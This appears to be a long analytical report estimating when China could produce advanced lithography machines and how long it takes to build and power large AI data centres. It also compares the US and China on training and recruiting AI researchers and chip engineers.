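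The starting dates are even less reliable. SMEE failed at its first task, and the state had to renew the programme in 2008. Counting 30 years from then moves the early estimate from 2032 to 2038. The most advanced Chinese machine came from Yuliangsheng, which apparently began only in 2022 and had a prototype immersion machine for SMIC to test by 2025. The global industry took 16 years to get from its first DUV research machine to its first immersion machine. A latecomer that can hire experienced engineers and knows what to build seems able to get through the early stages quickly, and a method that counts from the founding of an industry does not account for this.

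The estimate for EUV depends heavily on what counts as a prototype. ASML says it built its first working prototype in 2001, but VerWey writes that ASML assigned a small team to build one that year and succeeded five years later. If China's 2025 machine is more like ASML's 2001 machine than its machines of 2006 to 2008, the same addition gives 2044.

ASML is also the only company that has sold a commercial EUV machine. Nikon and Canon led the lithography market in the 1990s, but neither ever sold one. AI Futures Project discusses their failure, but its dates show only how long ASML took, so they don't account for the possibility that a company tries and never finishes.

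China has advantages that ASML lacked. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip that and many other dead ends. Its engineers can take apart ASML's older machines, and former ASML employees have helped them. The third phase of the Big Fund, the state's main chip investment fund, has about $48 billion and lithography is one of its stated targets, so suppliers don't need to wait for a business case as ASML's did. Chinese laboratories can also use AI systems far better than those of the 2010s. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which AI can already help write, and better simulation could replace some experiments. Engineers would still have to polish mirrors and run wafers to see what fails, so AI may not shorten the slowest steps by much.

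But Chinese suppliers start much further behind than Zeiss and Trumpf did, and a machine won't work if even one part is missing. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the resist for immersion machines. RSLaser, a Beijing company, has a prototype laser with the right wavelength, but it is for machines that make 90 nm and 65 nm chips. Export controls on other equipment also make it harder to run the advanced production lines where engineers would test a new lithography machine.

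Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to buy Chinese lithography machines. A toolmaker learns what is wrong with its machine by watching it process real wafers in a working fab, but a fab that can use an ASML machine loses yield and speed by trying a Chinese one. SMEE had a prototype of its 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold hardly any since. This obstacle is shrinking because SMIC can no longer buy new advanced immersion machines abroad, and because the government has required new fab capacity since late 2025 to source at least half of its equipment at home, although this doesn't guarantee that the Chinese machines will work well.

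China's advantages help most with getting a machine to work at all, while its handicaps matter most when making the machine reliable enough for a factory. China may therefore reach each prototype much sooner than ASML did and then lose some of that lead. Immersion DUV could easily arrive a few years earlier than forecast. For EUV, the product-level dates of 2037 to 2039 are a reasonable central estimate, with more room for delay than for early arrival.

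### Immersion machines: five in the first year

On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines. Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters the next day, cited a single anonymous source who identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The state set up Aishengna in 2023 with about $1 billion, and it has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and about twenty in 2027.

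Five machines count as mass production only in a loose sense, since ASML expected to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The first Chinese machines were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, which would test whether they worked on a production line. Potkin's source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

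The machine reportedly makes 28 nm chips with single exposures and can reach 7 nm through multipatterning. Aishengna has not published the machine's speed or overlay, the two figures needed to judge whether 7 nm is practical. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's test machine to an ASML model from 2008. Many critical parts still come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware, and late deliveries of these parts held output to five machines. The plan for twenty machines in 2027 therefore depends on Japanese suppliers or on Chinese substitutes that do not yet exist.

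### EUV: light but no chips

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers completed an EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills most of a factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The team had failed to match ASML's dimensions and made the machine larger to get more power. By December 2025 it had produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

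The team built the prototype partly from components salvaged from older ASML machines or bought second-hand, and from restricted Nikon and Canon parts. It is therefore better evidence of China's ability to assemble an EUV machine than of its ability to make the parts. About 100 recent graduates dismantle and reassemble parts of lithography machines, with a camera filming each desk, which is a sensible way to acquire tacit knowledge. Reuters' sources say optics are the main weakness. Zeiss takes months to produce its mirrors even with decades of practice, and the Chinese ones still needed a lot of refinement.

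Other Chinese groups are working on the light source separately. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt prototype that the company says is 90 percent Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. The company's specifications include a 1,000-watt laser, and the source converts a little over 2 percent of the laser's power into EUV light. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts. To reach that at the same efficiency, Langdao would need a laser of about 30,000 watts, roughly as powerful as one Gigaphoton had already built in Japan.

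A machine's output rises roughly in proportion to the power of its light source, so if an ASML machine exposes about 220 wafers an hour with 600 watts, the same machine with 15 watts would expose about six. ASML is now increasing that power further. In February 2026 it announced a source that can sustain 1,000 watts under customers' operating conditions, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology have reached around 100 watts by a different method, so Langdao's machine may not be the most powerful in China.

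Laboratories have reasons to publicise such results early. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that prototypes attract funding. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspected that China also hoped to persuade the United States and its allies that their export restrictions were pointless. These motives are less likely to explain the reported progress of the Shenzhen project, which is secret, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking that progress.

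### Which forecasts the new machines contradict

The forecasts concern different events, so the July machines do not necessarily show that forecasters were far too cautious, as headlines suggested. A prototype shows that a machine can work. After the first deliveries, customers find the machine's faults by using it in their fabs. Large-scale commercial use begins when chipmakers depend on many such machines to make chips for sale, and only this stage adds much to a country's computing power.

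AI Futures Project forecast large-scale use of Chinese machines at 7 nm, which has not happened yet. Its method can be updated with the July news. If the machine that China delivers in 2026 matches the ASML model that AI Futures Project dates to 2009, adding the six to nine years ASML took from there gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before. A Chinese fab making 7 nm chips in volume on domestic machines before about 2030 would contradict the forecast.

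The Swiss bank UBS looks more optimistic. In September 2026 its analysts expected high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. That forecast does not necessarily require machines that can make 7 nm chips. A company that builds fifty machines a year for 28 nm chips would arguably fulfil it, but would not fulfil AI Futures Project's forecast. Twenty machines in 2027 would put China on course for UBS's dates.

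The two agree on EUV. UBS expected no viable Chinese machine within a decade, and judged from patents that China was about where ASML had been in 2004, fifteen years before EUV chips went on sale. At the same pace from 2026, Chinese EUV chips would go on sale in about 2041. But the patents UBS examined cover light sources and lasers and contain little about mirrors, so China may be further behind than this comparison implies. In April, The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) had quoted Ahn as saying that a one-off demonstration was possible but volume manufacturing within ten years was unlikely.

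In March 2026, the chip analyst Dylan Patel, cited by AI Futures Project, predicted that China would have entirely Chinese-made DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The July news makes the DUV prediction more plausible, but the Japanese parts show how much work remains. The EUV prediction is hard to get wrong because "pre-commercial" is so broad that it could describe ASML's EUV machines at any point from 2006 to 2019.

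The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting project of the American research organisation RAND, avoided this vagueness by setting thresholds. In 2024 it asked forecasters whether a Chinese organisation would produce, before 2026, an immersion machine capable of at least 140 wafers an hour and, before 2030, an EUV machine capable of at least 90. The first deadline passed with no public evidence of such a machine. SMIC was still testing Yuliangsheng's machine, and the production that Reuters reported in July came too late to count. The EUV threshold also looks out of reach, because if the people close to the Shenzhen project are right about 2030, the machine will be making its first working chips at about the time it would need to expose 90 wafers an hour.

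ASML took eleven years to get from the first EUV test chips in 2008 to chips on sale in 2019. At that pace, China would be selling EUV chips in 2039 if it made test chips by the government's target of 2028, or in 2041 if it made them by the insiders' date of 2030. If it took half as long, it would be selling them between about 2034 and 2036. Until then, its most advanced chips will have to be made on immersion machines, most of them ASML's, with 34 exposures where its rivals need nine.

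## How long does it take to build and power a large computing cluster?

A company that has money, chips and electricity can build a large AI data centre in one to two years, or in about four months if it starts with an empty factory. Companies often lack the electricity. In some American regions it takes as long as seven years to connect a new data centre to the grid, and the fastest builders have avoided the wait by bringing in their own gas turbines. Electricity is much easier to get in China, but the largest known AI data centres there have less than a tenth of the computing capacity of America's largest, mainly because Chinese companies are short of chips.

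### Chips, building, cooling and network

Most of the money spent on a cluster goes on chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures a site by its IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to that. Where companies disclose little, Epoch AI estimates the power by counting the cooling units and working out how much heat they can remove. About 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

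A data center building is simple compared with a fab. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe started putting up the first two buildings in September 2024, with thousands of people working around the clock, and finished the first shell that December, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects.

Next, crews install electrical equipment and chillers, bring in racks of servers and link them into a network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this after the roof is complete, or longer if cooling or power is still missing. The first Abilene building took about nine months, with the chips arriving towards the end. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that about 50,000 accelerators were running by late September. A buyer can get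 chips running in three months only by ordering them well in advance, because memory and packaging are scarce.

Many of these jobs overlap, so a first building can open about a year after its walls start to go up, and later ones can follow every few months. If the electricity takes longer than that to arrive, it delays the opening.

### Why a grid connection takes years

The developer first asks the local utility how much power a site could get. It then files a formal request, often with a deposit and proof that it controls the land. Engineers model the grid with the new load to see which lines and transformers would overload at peak demand. They must also consider what would happen if the load suddenly disappeared. In Virginia, brief grid faults have caused data centres to switch to their backup supplies at the same time, which left power plants generating electricity that no one was using.

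After the studies, the utility and its customer sign an agreement on which upgrades the connection needs and who pays for them. The utility then orders equipment and builds the substations and lines. Finally, it energises the connection, and the data centre raises its demand in stages. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a study for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that some American utilities follow a fixed procedure for this process while others improvise.

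*A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a veteran developer who said that a few years earlier his company could get power almost anywhere in the United States within a year. Grid upgrades and connection may now take five to seven years or more. *Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist) gives seven years as the longest wait, and a KPMG survey of 100 senior leaders found delays of up to four years. These figures describe difficult regions and come partly from people complaining about delays, so the typical wait is probably shorter. The think tank Ember put the average wait in Europe's established data center hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) at seven to ten years in 2025.

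Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. A request costs little, so developers apply in several places and build wherever they can get power first. Some analysts think there are ten requests for every data centre that will be built. In May 2026 the Texan utility Oncor had more than 180 GW of large loads in its queue. That is more than the 154 GW peak demand of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Even after discounting requests to allow for delays and projects that may fail, PJM expects large loads to add 39 GW by 2030.

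Better procedures can shorten the studies considerably. CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs* describes a 90-day study for a large load that comes with its own power plant, proposed by the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across the central plains. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave six grid operators 60 days to show that their rules for large loads were adequate. Majkut and colleagues checked 30 criteria, judged that the operators plausibly met six, and expected piecemeal reform over several years.

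But a faster study does not shorten the wait for equipment or transmission lines. The International Energy Agency found in early 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for a large power transformer and two to three years for cables, almost twice as long as in 2021. It also estimated that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. For the United States, *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* estimates that a new line takes about a decade, and says that the backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s.

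The region also needs enough power plants, which wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. Berkeley Lab's widely quoted figures are for this queue, although people sometimes mistake them for the wait a data centre faces. The American Public Power Association, summarising the lab's July 2026 update, gives a median of well over three years from a power plant's request to its connection agreement, and more than five years from the request to commercial operation. Of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), the backlog fell from nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 1,919 GW in June 2026, partly because developers withdrew projects.

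High prices have brought little new power supply so far. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. After three years at the maximum price, the auction for 2028 attracted only 525 MW of new capacity, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. That is about half of what one gigawatt-scale data centre needs.

The most promising shortcut is for the data centre to agree to cut its demand when the grid operator asks. A grid built to meet peak demand has spare capacity most of the time, so the data centre can connect before the upgrades are finished. The Southwest Power Pool already offers such a service, and the customer gets an ordinary connection once the upgrades are ready. The drawback is that very expensive chips stand idle during the cuts unless the owner has batteries or generators to keep them running.

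### How Colossus and Abilene got power sooner

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, built its first large cluster in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to 24 April 2024. About 25,000 H100s were running by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, with 139 MW of IT power. That is 131 days, not far from the 122 days reported in Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

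xAI used the factory instead of putting up a new building, and ran mobile gas generators instead of waiting for grid power. The first generators arrived about four months before the cluster started up, according to Cleanview. By May 2025 the cluster had grown to 278 MW of IT power, but the grid was supplying only 150 MW, and xAI had asked for another 150 MW. The cluster reached 340 MW in July 2025.

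Colossus 2, also in Memphis, shows that the method works at a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing, beside an existing building, to February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power by October 2025 and 946 MW by June 2026, less than sixteen months after work began. xAI put the gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. They stand on the site of a former power plant that still had its high-voltage lines. In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data centre, with 1,246 MW and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s.

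Crusoe had to construct the buildings at Abilene, but it could start running them before all of the power was ready. Land clearing began at the end of May 2024, and the first building was running sixteen months later with 103 MW. The site already had a 200 MW substation from 2022, enough for the first two buildings. A second substation, with 1 GW of capacity, looked unfinished in January 2026 and complete by July. In the meantime, Crusoe built a gas plant on the site. Cleanview reports that Crusoe ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and finished 360 MW of generation in January 2026.

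Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight Abilene buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up by early November, bringing the site to 824 MW about 29 months after construction began.

Builders who start now may find Crusoe's approach harder to copy. On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection, but builders must wait for turbines instead, and that wait was short in 2024 and is now long. Crusoe ordered early, and its turbines are compact machines derived from aircraft engines, which are easier to install than the much larger turbines in a conventional power station. Much of the industry has since turned to on-site power. Majkut and colleagues cite one forecast of more than 40 GW of data centres with their own generation and a count of 28 GW of gas plants in development to supply such sites. OpenAI's partners alone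 are building 6.8 GW, and Cleanview finds that their later sites are taking longer and costing more than those of competitors.

### China has the electricity

China generated 10,580 TWh of electricity in 2025 and the United States 4,520 TWh, according to Keenable, which takes the figures from Wikipedia. China also added more than 500 GW of generating capacity that year, roughly ten times as much as the United States. Most of it was solar and wind, which produce far less on average than their rated capacity, so growth in output is a fairer measure. If China's output grows by 5 percent a year, close to its recent rate, it adds about 500 TWh annually, equivalent to 57 GW running day and night. The 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, would together need 20.4 GW at full capacity.

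China also builds transmission lines faster. In August 2023, the state grid company started building a line from Hami in Xinjiang to Chongqing, and it put the line into service in June 2025. The line is about 2,260 kilometres long and can carry 8 GW.

Data centres can also be built near sources of power. In 2022 the Chinese government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a programme to place data centres in western and northern regions with cheap land and electricity and connect them to users in the crowded east. It designated eight national hubs, including Inner Mongolia. Hanso (2025) reports in *More than Meets the AI* that a year later the country had 633 large and very large data centres, many of them for ordinary computing.

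Inner Mongolia has since become a centre of AI construction. Its computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years and reached 363,000 petaflops by August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Trivium China (2026) compared the region's 277,000 petaflops of AI compute in May to the whole of Colossus 1. If both figures use the same measure, the region had about a quarter as much compute in August as Colossus 2 alone has now.

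Chinese builders are not obviously faster at constructing the data centres themselves. The table uses Epoch AI's records, including *Huawei Horinger* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which cover two of China's largest known AI sites. The last column divides power by compute.

| Site | Work began | First building running | Months | IT power, autumn 2026 (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
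| Colossus 1 | Apr 2024 | Aug 2024 | 4 | 340 | 276,000 | 1.2 |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 8 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.8 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | 16 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.8 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Mar 2024 | Jul 2025 | 15 | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Oct 2023 | Jun 2025 | 20 | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 |

Land and public consent do not seem to delay the Chinese sites. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), summarising a CNN report, notes that China's data centres have not met the public opposition that American ones face. In Horinger, whole villages made way for them. Yet one of Huawei's buildings there was complete except for some cooling towers in February 2025 and did not start running until May 2026. A shortage of chips is a plausible reason, since a company gains nothing by finishing the cooling before the chips arrive.

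### Empty racks and scarce chips

Reports of idle data centres seem to contradict the idea that China is short of compute. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing resources were unused. Trivium China notes that Beijing has repeatedly warned local officials against wastefully building low-quality data centres. Even in the Horinger area, where the big companies are, reported rack occupancy is only about 76 percent.

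Data centres can sit half-empty while AI companies are short of compute, because computing capacity is not interchangeable. Local governments and inexperienced investors built many centres to attract subsidies or prestige, and some of these have weak or mismatched chips, have poor networks or are too far from their users. A company training a leading model needs tens of thousands of good accelerators in one place, which a hundred half-empty centres cannot provide. Good sites do fill up. In Ulanqab, the energy company Envision had customers for the entire first phase of its new campus, according to China Money Network.

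DeepSeek's plans show that chips are the scarce input in China. The company is building a site in Inner Mongolia meant to reach about a gigawatt, and it wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators for part of it. TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. A US developer building a site of this size would more likely be limited by the supply of turbines to generate power.

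### Can spare power make up for scarce chips?

Huawei's site at Horinger uses about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same compute. The comparison is rough because the 90 percent range for Horinger's compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents (Cottier and Bye 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The gap is also partly due to chip generation, since Colossus 2 uses newer Nvidia chips than the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, which needed 1.4 kW each. The gap may grow, as Epoch AI projects that the next building at Horinger, which will use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, will add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents.

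China can afford the extra electricity. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a gigawatt all year costs about $530 million, a little over 1 percent of the $44 billion cost of building a gigawatt of computing capacity. To match Colossus 2 with the chips it has at Horinger, Huawei would need about 3.1 GW of IT power, or perhaps 4 GW with cooling. Four gigawatts is about a third of 1 percent of China's electricity.

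It would also need about 1.9 million Ascend 910C chips, which Cottier and Bye rate at 0.76 H100-equivalents each. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of them in total by the end of March 2026. Spare power therefore lets China use chips that American companies would reject as wasteful, and run older ones for longer, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

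Power delays thus slow the United States more than China, though they have not yet stopped the leading American companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, even when waits for grid connections were at their worst. The companies have kept building quickly by paying for gas plants and moving to places such as Texas, where fuel is plentiful and permits are easier to get. Smaller countries have fewer options. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW of AI data centres would use about a quarter of Japan's power, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. These countries could each power a few gigawatt-scale sites, but probably could not match an American or Chinese build-out with their present grids.

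America's advantage may not last. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030, because it might have EUV machines by then while American companies run into worse power shortages. Judging by ASML's history, China is unlikely to make chips with EUV machines until well into the 2030s. But the argument about power does not depend on EUV. If China made enough mediocre chips on its older machines, it could plug them in within 15 to 20 months of clearing the land, or within a few months in buildings that already stood empty. In that time, an American company without turbines on order might still be waiting for a transformer.

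## How long does it take to train or recruit the people?

Someone who leaves school needs roughly five to ten years to become a useful AI researcher, and ten to fifteen years to become an engineer who can lead work on an advanced chipmaking process. A state can skip most of that wait by hiring experienced people, and China has done so in both fields. It now trains AI researchers at home in large numbers, but its most advanced chip projects still depend on people who learned their trade at TSMC, Samsung or ASML.

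### Study and practice

An AI researcher usually takes a four-year first degree in computer science, mathematics or something close to them, and often a doctorate, which adds four to six years. Many people at AI companies skip the doctorate. Even with one, the path can be short. Yang Zhilin finished his first degree at Tsinghua University in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2023, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

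AI researchers learn quickly because much of the field's work is public and small experiments are cheap. A student can read about a method and try it on a small model in the same week. Training very large models is harder to learn, because people can only practise it at an organisation with a large cluster.

A leading fab needs process engineers, who develop and adjust the hundreds of steps that make a chip, and equipment engineers, who keep the machines within their tolerances. Their degrees take about as long as an AI researcher's, but they have much more to learn afterwards. If C.C. Wei of TSMC is right that a new process takes five to seven years to develop, equip and ramp up, an engineer needs that long to see even one through.

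A wafer spends months in the fab, which also limits how fast an engineer can learn. If each full trial takes three months, an engineer can run about four a year, one after another, whereas an AI researcher can run hundreds of small experiments.

Much of what the engineer learns is also tacit knowledge. When chips fail, the cause may be the lithography machine or a cleaning step weeks earlier, and people who have seen similar failures find it sooner. AI Futures Project suggests that China's chipmakers, which are younger and smaller than ASML's main customers, may be worse at telling these causes apart. Some of the knowledge is also spread across the members of teams that span several companies, so a state that hires one member gets only part of it. The manager responsible for EUV at TSMC, for example, described his company and ASML as "one team".

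In 2021 CSET asked seven semiconductor experts what held back China's production of chipmaking equipment, and they rated people with technical know-how as the most important bottleneck. The panel was small, and it answered before the 2022 export controls made foreign machines and parts harder to get. But its answer fits the history of lithography, where China has had money and published research for years and has still produced few machines.

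### Where leading AI researchers train and work

The most widely used figures come from MacroPolo, a think tank that the Paulson Institute ran in Chicago. It sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts a fifth to a quarter of submissions, and traced where each had studied and was working. It used the country of each person's first degree as a rough guide to nationality.

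In the 2019 sample of 675 researchers, 29 percent had taken their first degree in China and 20 percent in the United States. But 59 percent worked at American institutions and only 11 percent at Chinese ones, so America's lead depended on people it had attracted from elsewhere. By 2022 China's share of first degrees had risen to 47 percent, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The share of researchers working at American institutions had fallen to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese institutions had risen to 28 percent. The share working outside their home country also fell, from 55 to 42 percent.

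The Economist repeated the exercise in March 2026 with 600 papers from the December 2025 conference. Half of the researchers had started out in China, and 12 percent in the United States. For the first time, more of the papers had lead authors based in China than in the United States or Europe.

China's share of first degrees therefore grew by 18 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 but by only about three in the next three years. The larger change since 2022 may be in where these people work. Conference papers measure this imperfectly, because the leading American AI companies now keep much of their best work secret, and researchers who don't publish drop out of the sample. MacroPolo also found that the United States was still by far the most common workplace for the top 2 percent.

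### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) looks at the backgrounds of the 223 people credited on the first five papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025. OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, listed past employers and universities for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, and 31 of the 49 had stayed only a year.

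A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. The home-trained share had barely changed, at 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5 percent. The 80 with American experience averaged the most citations, so foreign training still seemed to have some benefit.

These figures probably understate how home-grown DeepSeek is. OpenAlex can merge people who have the same name, which is a serious problem with Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. Such an error makes a Chinese researcher appear to have studied or worked abroad, and usually adds citations. Some of the careers look wrong. Zegart and Johnston's list of current employers includes Boston Children's Hospital, and they put DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among the people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he isn't known to have studied or worked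 abroad.

DeepSeek shows that a Chinese laboratory can recruit most of its staff within China, which hardly anyone could have said of a Chinese chip-equipment company. But it is only one company, and it is known for hiring young graduates of Chinese universities, so it can't represent the whole country.

### Who goes back to China

Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, followed up on the 675 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 100 of whom had come from China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who took American doctorates had stayed in the United States. The 87 who remained are close to that rate, so years of political tension had made little difference to this group.

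Sheehan and Zhuang's result is compatible with the Hoover Institution's finding that 70.3 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors had ended up in China, because the two studies sampled different people. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and checked who had left, while the Hoover study started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers. Most people who do that live in China, so the Hoover figure doesn't measure how likely a Chinese researcher in California is to go home.

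A few returnees can matter a great deal. Of the ten who went back, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A doctoral student in Texas told the same reporters that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around him were returning. That is one student's impression, but it concerns people graduating now, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already established or well into their training in 2019.

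The United States has more reason to worry about people who never come. Since 2018, Chinese students have faced visa restrictions, long renewal delays and talk of a complete ban. Chinese universities and companies have also improved, so ambitious students have less need to leave. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, which summarises a 2026 New York Times article, gives two further reasons, cuts in American research funding and generous Chinese offers of pay and relocation.

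The newest enrolment figures are less clear evidence about China. International enrolment in science and engineering at American institutions fell 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, but FASEB's *Washington Update* attributes most of that to a 24 percent drop in master's students from India. A fall in enrolment leaves laboratories with fewer recruits only once the missing students would have finished their degrees, so most of the effect of a visa decision made in 2025 will appear around 2030.

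### China limits who can leave

China has begun to restrict foreign travel by its AI staff. The controls started at DeepSeek. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba, needed official approval to go abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Beijing had long applied such rules to managers of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields.

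On 15 September, new exit rules gave the government a broader legal basis for stopping citizens from leaving. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that it can now do so if they have broken rules on technology exports and endangered "industrial or technological security". Two weeks later, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) and other outlets reported that some spouses and children also needed approval. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, notes that this requirement applies even to short trips, but is not a blanket ban and may not cover every restricted employee's family.

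The controls protect China from the kind of hiring it has done itself, but they may also deter recruits. A Chinese researcher at an American company who is thinking of going home now has to consider that the move could be hard to reverse and that a spouse might need permission to take a holiday.

### How hiring shortens the wait for chip engineers

Liang Mong Song is the best-known example of an engineer whose moves changed the position of companies. He spent about seventeen years at TSMC, left in 2009 and then worked for Samsung, which soon caught up with TSMC in a new type of transistor. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, which was then making 28 nm chips. SMIC began volume production at 14 nm two years later and went on to 7 nm. According to AI Futures Project, Liang and the engineers he brought with him made SMIC a global player.

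Liang wrote in a 2020 resignation letter that more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years, and that this normally took a company ten years or more. He ended up staying, but he was in a dispute with his board when he wrote the letter and had good reason to present his work favourably. SMIC had also started on 14 nm in 2015, with help from Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec. But even if Liang saved only half the time he claimed, no training programme could have saved as much.

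He succeeded at a company that could still buy ASML's immersion machines. An engineer's experience with a machine is worth much less without the machine, which is probably why hiring helped SMIC reach 7 nm so fast and has helped less since.

China has also tried to get EUV machines by hiring the people who build them. Sources in the Shenzhen EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the inside knowledge of former ASML employees. Reuters also found that China's drive to recruit chip experts abroad, which began in 2019, offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000, far less than the cost of a single EUV machine.

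However, ASML's engineers know mainly how to design the machine and make its parts work together. Most of its more than 100,000 components come from ASML's 5,100 suppliers. Someone who spent twenty years at ASML may know exactly what a mirror has to do but not how Zeiss polishes it. To build a complete machine by recruiting people, China would need to hire from dozens of specialist firms, some of which have only a handful of employees who understand the critical step.

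### What governments and employers can do about it

In October 2022 the United States restricted people as well as goods. "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the country, now need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese fabs. For processors, the rule covers chips made at 16 or 14 nm and below. American equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese plants within days, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

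The rule did the most harm to fabs that relied on visiting engineers to install and repair their machines. It does less to stop individuals who have decided to work for China. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, gave up his American citizenship and remained its chairman. The rule also does not cover Taiwanese, Korean and Dutch citizens who work outside the United States, who have much of the experience China wants.

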